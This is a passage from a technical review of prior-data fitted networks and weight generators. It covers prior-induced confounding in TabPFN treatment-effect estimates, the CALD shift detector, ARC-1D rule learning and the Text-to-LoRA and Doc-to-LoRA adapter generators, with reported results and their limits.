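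A simple fix is to give the network only the nearest neighbours of each query. Nagler's formula selects 22 neighbours from 1,000 rows and 60 from 10,000. With this change, the bias continued to fall beyond 1,000 rows, but the variance was slightly higher. This doesn't suit MotherNet, which would have to generate a new child network for every query.

The test used the 2022 model, and later designs differ. TabICLv2, for example, scales its attention scores by a factor that depends on the number of rows, so its attention can sharpen as the table grows, and Nagler's lower bound does not apply directly to such a model. In newer tests by Hülskamp and colleagues, however, the gap between TabICLv2 and the sampler was still noticeable at large contexts when few training tables were that large.

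### A bias that fades too slowly

A bias that shrinks with more data can still make estimates overconfident if the reported uncertainty shrinks faster. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the average treatment effect.

Doctors often give a treatment to sicker patients. Comparing treated and untreated patients in medical records then mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of being sicker, which is called confounding. A model can correct for this by estimating how the outcome depends on both severity and treatment. But if regularisation makes the estimated effect of severity too small, the estimated effect of the treatment will include the rest, making the treatment look worse than it is.

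Suppose half the patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severe illness adds 2 to the size of a tumour, and treatment subtracts 1. On average, treated patients have tumours 0.2 larger than untreated ones. A model that uses the correct effect of severity finds the treatment effect of −1. If the model halves the effect of severity but fits treatment freely, it estimates a treatment effect of −0.4.

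In a linear model with a fixed penalty, this bias disappears quickly as data accumulate. With flexible functions, it may shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate at which the uncertainty interval narrows. If the bias falls as $n^{-1/4}$, 100 times as many rows make the interval 10 times narrower but the bias only about 3 times smaller, so the interval eventually excludes the true effect.

Melnychuk and colleagues found the conditions for such a bias in the priors of TabPFN and two PFNs built for causal questions. They drew 512 synthetic datasets of 10,000 rows from each prior and compared the true treatment effect with the plain difference between groups. For TabPFN, they had to add treatments themselves, in the style of its synthetic labels. The two quantities were usually close, so the synthetic data contain little confounding, probably because a prior that draws the treatment and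 outcome rules separately will rarely make both depend on the same columns.

They call the result prior-induced confounding bias and argue that more data does not always remove it. With some very general priors, it may never vanish. With a sufficiently expressive prior, the estimate can converge to the true effect, but too slowly for its uncertainty to be reliable. Statisticians already knew of the problem in other Bayesian models, where it is called "regularization-induced confounding bias", so the PFN's bias comes from its prior rather than from amortisation.

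Their correction uses two predictions for each patient. Let $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ be the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and $\pi(x)$ the predicted probability of treatment. For a patient with treatment $a$ (1 or 0) and outcome $y$, they compute

$$\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) + \frac{a - \pi(x)}{\pi(x)\,(1-\pi(x))}\,\big(y - \mu_a(x)\big)$$

and average the result over patients. The first two terms are the model's own estimate. The last term adds back its errors, with more weight on patients whose treatment was unexpected.

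In the example, the model with the halved severity effect predicts tumours that are 0.2 too small for severe treated patients and 0.8 too small for severe untreated ones. For mild patients, its predictions are 0.8 too large with treatment and 0.2 too large without. In both groups, the actual size minus the predicted size is 0.6 lower with treatment than without. Adding this −0.6 to the original estimate of −0.4 gives −1, the true effect.

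The correction works in large samples if the product of the errors in the estimated outcomes and treatment probabilities falls faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it does when each error falls at the rate $n^{-1/3}$. The theorem also requires treatment probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, and functions that are not too flexible. Because TabPFN gives a separate distribution for each patient rather than a distribution over whole functions, Melnychuk and colleagues add a procedure for sampling whole functions. They report that the corrected uncertainty approaches that of a standard statistical estimator and is well calibrated on smaller samples.

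TabPFN satisfies these conditions only approximately. In tests on synthetic data, the product of the two errors, scaled by $\sqrt{n}$, fell at first but rose again above about 5,000 training rows. Melnychuk and colleagues trace this to inaccurate estimates of treatment probabilities near 0 and 1. Small errors matter there because a patient with a 1% chance of treatment gets a weight of 100, and estimating that chance as 2% halves the weight.

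### Queries that differ from the context

In practice, the context and the queries may come from different sources, for example when one hospital's records serve as the context for predictions about another hospital's patients. Standard synthetic priors draw context and query rows from the same process, so a PFN's pretraining includes no such shift.

A good model can in principle extrapolate if only the inputs change and age affects the disease by the same rule everywhere. If the rule changes, for example because the new hospital defines the diagnosis differently, the context lacks the information needed for a correct prediction, and a network trained by gradient descent on the same rows fails too.

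In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) describe PFNs as largely inheriting the brittleness of classical machine learning. They tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 on 14 datasets with a known shift. Seven were ordinary tables, and seven were images or texts that a pretrained network had converted into columns of numbers. The shift was harmful, which they defined as lowering accuracy by more than about 4.8 points, on seven of the 14 datasets. Losses on those datasets ranged from 7.4 points on a set of online comments to 83.5 on a table about forest cover. On a census table, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, so unfamiliar queries are not always harder.

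These experiments compare methods of detecting a shift, so they don't show whether a gradient-trained model would have lost less accuracy. The BeyondArena results are better evidence. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best tuned models on data from later dates and new groups, at least for tables of up to 100,000 rows. This suggests that amortisation doesn't consistently worsen predictions under this kind of shift.

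### Detecting a harmful shift

A user usually learns the true labels too late to notice that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, a detector that needs no labels for the new rows but does need labelled "anchor" rows from the same source as the context.

CALD first records the PFN's predictions for a batch of 128 new rows. It then trains the network's final layers for 50 gradient steps to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting the recorded predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict when the new rows resemble the anchors, so the loss on the anchors stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the network can change its predictions for them without disturbing those for the anchors, and the anchor loss falls further. A low anchor loss therefore suggests that the new rows are unfamiliar to the network. CALD discards the changed weights afterwards, so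 this training does not affect the PFN's predictions.

To decide how low is too low, CALD repeats the procedure on $K$ batches known to come from the original source. It raises an alarm if the new anchor loss falls in the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of those results. When there is no shift, the new result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and this limits the probability of a false alarm to

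$$\alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 50$, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 7%. It applies only if the user fixes all the settings in advance. In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate using data known to be shifted, so the guarantee does not cover those results. They report that a fixed learning rate detected shifts about as well on average and gave false-alarm rates close to the limit.

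The limit also covers only batches with no shift at all, while users would prefer silence on harmless shifts too. Averaging the published rates over the seven harmful and seven harmless datasets gives:

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICLv2 | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN-2.5 | 77% | 47% |
| Highest class probability only | 95% | 45% |
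| GradOrth, a gradient-based score | 76% | 64% |

On average, CALD with TabICLv2 has the best balance, but its lead over simply checking the model's confidence is modest. Individual results vary widely. With TabPFN-2.5, CALD detected the shift in a set of tissue images only 19% of the time. With either model, it almost always raised an alarm on a harmless shift in bank marketing data.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss should be lower on shifted data, but only for very large shifts. The theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it. When they measured the underlying mechanism directly, the two training aims conflicted more on familiar data than on shifted data in nine of the ten. The mechanism seems real, but the theorem does not guarantee detection for shifts of the size seen in practice.

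They also prove that no detector of this type can perfectly track how much a shift harms accuracy. Accuracy changes only if the shift moves rows into or out of the regions where the model makes mistakes, whereas the detector reacts to movement anywhere. The detector also does not cover changes in the rule linking inputs to labels, since the unlabelled rows may look exactly as before.

Disagreement between independently trained PFNs is another possible warning sign that needs no labels. Hülskamp and colleagues found that full-size TabICLv2 networks chose different classes for about 1.0% of rows on a typical TabArena dataset within the prior's range, and for 2.2% on a typical BeyondArena dataset outside it. This difference just missed statistical significance, but a finer measure based on the full predicted probabilities showed a clear difference. Some of the BeyondArena tables were outside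 the range only because they were too large or had too many columns, so the increase does not isolate the effect of shifted queries.

### Training for shift in advance

Developers can also include shift in the prior, so that the network trains on shifted data. Drift-Resilient TabPFN does this with synthetic causal models whose relationships change over time. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it did not close the gap. Accuracy on the shifted rows fell by an average of 1.4 points across the 14 datasets and 2.2 points across those with harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful. Accuracy got measurably worse on three of the image datasets.

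Many of those shifts, such as a change from photographs to drawings, have little in common with gradual change over time, so the result is weak evidence against the method on the gradually changing data it was built for. But it suggests that training on one family of shifts may not help with another, just as training on smooth functions did not enable MotherNet to handle jumps.

O'Prior takes a broader approach by deliberately adding confounding, structured gaps in the data and misleading differences between context and queries. According to *What You Pretrain On Matters*, an account of the same work, standard priors leave these out and are therefore too well behaved. O'Prior's developers leave tests on benchmarks designed for distribution shift to future work, so it is not yet known whether pretraining on these features helps where Drift-Resilient TabPFN did not.

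## Weight generation from demonstrations and text

Tables suit weight generation well because developers can invent as many as they need. The full variety of puzzles and documents is harder to simulate, so weight generators for them usually learn from fewer kinds of task. Fehr and Torr tested weight generation on a very small scale in *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), using child networks of about 1,400 weights and three examples per task.

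### Rules for rows of coloured cells

Their puzzles come from ARC-1D. Each puzzle shows how a hidden rule changes three rows of coloured cells, and the solver must apply the same rule to a fourth row. With colours written as digits, one demonstration might show 0033300 becoming 0003330.

The demonstrations contain no noise, but a network can still infer the wrong rule from them. The example fits both "move the block one cell to the right" and "move the block until one cell is left before the edge". Regularisation here means preferring the right rule among those that fit.

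Fehr and Torr used 14 transformations, such as moving, mirroring and filling, with 40 training puzzles for each. Recolouring and shifting these puzzles gave about 561,000 training examples, but they still covered only the same 14 transformations.

The child is a transformer with three layers and a width of 4, plus small convolutions that mix neighbouring cells. It takes its colour embeddings from the generator, which is another tiny transformer. The generator compresses the three demonstrations into 4 numbers, which a decoder expands to 8 and then to the child's 1,204 generated weights. Each child's generated weights are therefore a weighted sum of 8 learned patterns, compared with up to 4,096 in MotherNet.

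Three of the four pairs in the training loss are demonstrations that the generator has read, and the fourth is held out. If the labels were noisy, the loss on the demonstrations would reward overfitting. Here the labels are exact, so reproducing them does no harm, and the loss on the fourth pair rewards finding the right rule. Fehr and Torr also trained the generator with weight decay and dropout, and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

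### Known rules, combined rules and new rules

In one version, the generator also received a task ID, a code for which of the 14 transformations the puzzle used. In the other, it had only the demonstrations. An answer counts as exact if every cell is right:

| Test | Measure | With task ID | Without task ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles, known transformations | Exact answers | 93.0% | 57.4% |
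| Two known transformations combined | Exact answers | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| | Correct cells | 67.7% | 75.5% |
| Transformation left out of training | Exact answers | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| | Correct cells | 68.5% | 81.9% |

Networks of 2,400 weights, each trained by gradient descent on a single transformation, averaged 98.9%. The generated networks with task IDs came fairly close. But each directly trained network had tens of thousands of examples of its transformation, while the generator had three demonstrations of the puzzle it was solving. Fehr and Torr do not report results for a network trained by gradient descent on the same three demonstrations, which would test the regularisation claim.

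The generated networks represent reusable rules. When Fehr and Torr generated a network from one puzzle and applied it to other puzzles with the same transformation, accuracy stayed close to its original level.

It is less clear how much the demonstrations helped when there was no task ID. An ordinary network of about 10,000 weights, trained on all the transformations together without IDs, performed about as well as the generator. That network apparently received no demonstrations, only the row to be transformed. The row can reveal the rule, since stray cells suggest that the task is to remove noise.

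The 9.1% average on new transformations also overstates the results. Fehr and Torr left out 14 transformations in turn, and the generator produced no exact answers for ten of them. Most of the average comes from copying a one-colour pattern, which reached 96% while the multicoloured version stayed in training. Without that case, the average is 2.5%. In the reverse test, with the multicoloured version left out, the generator got 0%. It seems to have handled a special case of a rule it was trained on, but not a more general rule.

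The share of correct cells is also a generous measure. In a row of 25 cells, moving a block by one step changes only two, so copying the input unchanged would score 92%.

### Why removing the task ID helped

With a task ID, the generator can learn 14 sets of weights and look up the right one, so inferring the rule from the demonstrations would do little to reduce its training loss. Without the ID, it has to use the demonstrations, and related transformations end up with similar weights. A simple classifier identified the transformation from the generated weights every time when the generator had IDs, but only 60.9% of the time when it did not. The classifier mostly confused related rules, such as the different moves.

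Removing the ID, which the developer chooses to do before meta-training, thus acts as regularisation across tasks. Like a stronger penalty in per-dataset training, it worsens the fit to the training tasks and improves performance on new ones. Performance fell by 35.6 points on known transformations and rose by only 8.9 on new ones.

Part of that gain may come from how Fehr and Torr ran the test. A new transformation has no ID, so they gave the generator a vector of zeros instead. It had never received that input in training, which could partly explain its failure. Hiding the ID in a random share of training puzzles would separate the two explanations and might keep more of the accuracy on known rules.

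### Adapters, and whether to copy them

Generating all the weights of a language model would be impractical, so researchers generate a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the adapter adds a product of two thin matrices to some of them:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

For a rank-8 adapter to a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix $W$, the generator outputs 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million. MotherNet reduces its output in the same way. Gradient descent normally fits an adapter to examples of one task.

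In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) built a generator that takes a written description of a task and outputs an adapter for it. They compared two ways to train it. In the first, gradient descent fits an adapter to each training task, and the generator learns to reproduce those weights. The second applies the generated adapter to the language model and trains the generator on end-task loss, which scores the model's answers.

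According to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*, a generator trained on end tasks averaged 66.3% on benchmarks outside the training set, while one trained to copy existing adapters averaged 61.8%. Copying can work well on familiar tasks, as a generator trained to reproduce nine adapters matched their performance on the corresponding test sets.

One problem with copying adapter weights is that different weights can have the same effect, which probably also hampered the distribution estimators of Mittal and colleagues. If the training adapters for similar descriptions have different but equivalent weights, the output with the lowest squared error is the average of those weights, which may have no effect on the model.

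Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters trained separately on different documents are nearly orthogonal, meaning they share almost no direction, while generated adapters are much more alike. Separately trained adapters may therefore have little shared structure for a generator to learn.

Copying also passes on whatever regularisation the original training had. If an adapter overfitted its training examples, the copying loss rewards the generator for reproducing the overfitted weights. End-task loss gives no such reward in Text-to-LoRA, because the generator's input is only the task description, not the examples used to score its weights.

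*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives average accuracies for the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8% |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6% |
| One adapter trained on all 479 training tasks | 66.3% |
| Adapter generated from the description | 67.7% |

The generated adapters beat the plain prompt by 7.1 points but the single shared adapter by only 1.4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on many tasks rather than from tailoring the weights to each one. On eight of the benchmarks, adapters trained by gradient descent on the task itself averaged 75.8%, compared with about 74% for generated ones. The Decoder reports that the generator does worse the further a task is from its training tasks.

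### From a document to an adapter

The later *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates an adapter from a document instead of a task description. With this adapter, a language model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

The language model processes the document, and the generator takes the resulting activations from every layer. For each layer, the generator uses attention to collect information from the whole document into 8 learned vectors. Each vector then becomes one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, which makes an adapter of rank 8. The generator splits a long document into chunks and joins their adapters, so the total rank grows with document length.

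Training uses neither existing adapters nor correct answers as its target. It uses the same language model with the document in its prompt. If $D$ is the document, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer, the generator $g_\varphi$ minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y \mid x, D)\ \Big\|\ p_{g_\varphi(D)}(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The model produces the first distribution with the document in its prompt, and the second with the adapter and no document. This amortises distillation, which Müller and colleagues applied to one table at a time when they trained a small network on TabPFN's probabilities. The generator does not receive the questions, so its loss covers held-out queries. Halfway through training, matching these probabilities scored 0.819 on the reading test SQuAD, compared with 0.763 for training only on the words of the answers.

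Charakorn and colleagues also distilled individual documents by gradient descent, using questions that another language model had written. On 100 SQuAD passages, with scores relative to the model with the passage in its prompt, the results were:

| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated adapter | 0.866 | 0.09 seconds |
| Gradient descent, 20 written questions | 0.506 | 129 seconds |
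| Gradient descent, 100 written questions | 0.650 | 631 seconds |
| Gradient descent on the test question itself | 0.988 | 9 seconds |

The last row is an upper bound, since nobody knows the question in advance. In the realistic comparison, the generated adapter did much better than the one trained by gradient descent on a few dozen questions. Those questions cover only part of what someone might ask about a passage, whereas the generator had learned from about 3.2 million texts, most of them with ten questions each. Charakorn and colleagues argue that these examples together regularise the generator. They also expect that training on hundreds or thousands of questions would let gradient descent outperform it.

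Putting the passage in the prompt still gave the best answers, just as TabPFN beats MotherNet, but the adapter used less memory. With a document of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the prompt needed over 12 gigabytes of extra memory and the adapter needed under 50 megabytes.

### Documents and questions outside the training range

The meta-training data included training examples from the reading tests SQuAD, DROP and ROPES. Removing these examples raised the score slightly on SQuAD and ROPES but lowered it on DROP from 0.655 to 0.574. The generator still beat gradient descent with 20 questions on all three tests, so its advantage did not depend on having been trained on those formats.

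Length was a harder test. The longest training document had 2,344 tokens, while the test documents had up to 32,000. The scores are again relative to the model with the document in its prompt, cut short where necessary:

| Benchmark | Generated adapter | Gradient descent, 25 written questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| QASPER | 0.53 | 0.48 |

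On two of the three benchmarks, both methods lost about half of the performance that prompting achieved. In a simpler test, finding one number hidden in filler text, a generator trained on at most 256 tokens remained almost perfectly accurate up to 40,000 tokens. It can handle the longer text because it processes the text in separate chunks, only one of which contains the answer. As with the convolutional neural processes, a suitable assumption in the architecture lets the model work beyond the range covered in training.

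The generated adapter most clearly hurt performance on questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the original questions. The generated adapter scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the unmodified model with this sentence in its prompt and 0.211 for an adapter trained by gradient descent.

Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the generator had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every training question was. The ridge generator failed on large weights for the same kind of reason, since a preference that suited its training tasks did damage elsewhere. Their suggested remedy is also to change the meta-training data, by adding questions unrelated to the document.

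A generated adapter can also be useless when the prompt already contains the same information. In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) generated adapters from a software tool's documentation and a few examples of its use, then tested a small language model on four benchmarks. Five examples in the prompt raised the success rate by 21.5 points and the documentation raised it by 5, but the adapter added nothing. Kumar kept the examples in the prompt, so this result does not show how well an adapter could replace them. The generator's training data, which were altered copies of existing examples, may also have been too narrow.

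### When tasks are scarce

Text-to-LoRA had only 479 training tasks, and the ARC-1D generator had 14 rules. The transformers in the linear-regression experiments still memorised their tasks when they had this few. Charakorn and colleagues report in a conference slide on Text-to-LoRA that accuracy on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks, as it did for iLTM with the number of tables. Doc-to-LoRA had millions of documents, but almost all its training tasks were of one kind, answering a question about the document.

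*SHINE* (2026) also turns text into adapters. Because good question-and-answer data is scarce, it first trains the generator on reconstruction, in which the adapted model has to reproduce the text that the generator read. Any text works for this, but the loss rewards storing the text, so a second stage of training on questions is needed to teach the model to use it.

A language model also has knowledge that a small child network lacks, so an adapter only has to redirect the model's existing abilities. This may be why 479 tasks were enough for Text-to-LoRA to come within two points of conventional adapters. The ARC-1D generator had no such knowledge available and had to produce nearly all of its child network's weights.

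When there are few kinds of task to train on, developers can also regularise the generator's output during meta-training. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) train a generator that takes a single question and outputs a mean and a spread for an adapter's weights. Training draws adapters at random from this distribution and scores their answers. At test time, using the mean alone improved accuracy by 4.6 to 11.7% over a generator trained to output a single set of weights. The distribution estimators of Mittal and colleagues mostly performed worse than single sets of weights, but their estimators had to match a posterior over weights, whereas Khan and colleagues score only the answers. Since the mean alone does better, the random variation during training probably works much like dropout, favouring adapters that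 still give good answers when their weights change slightly.
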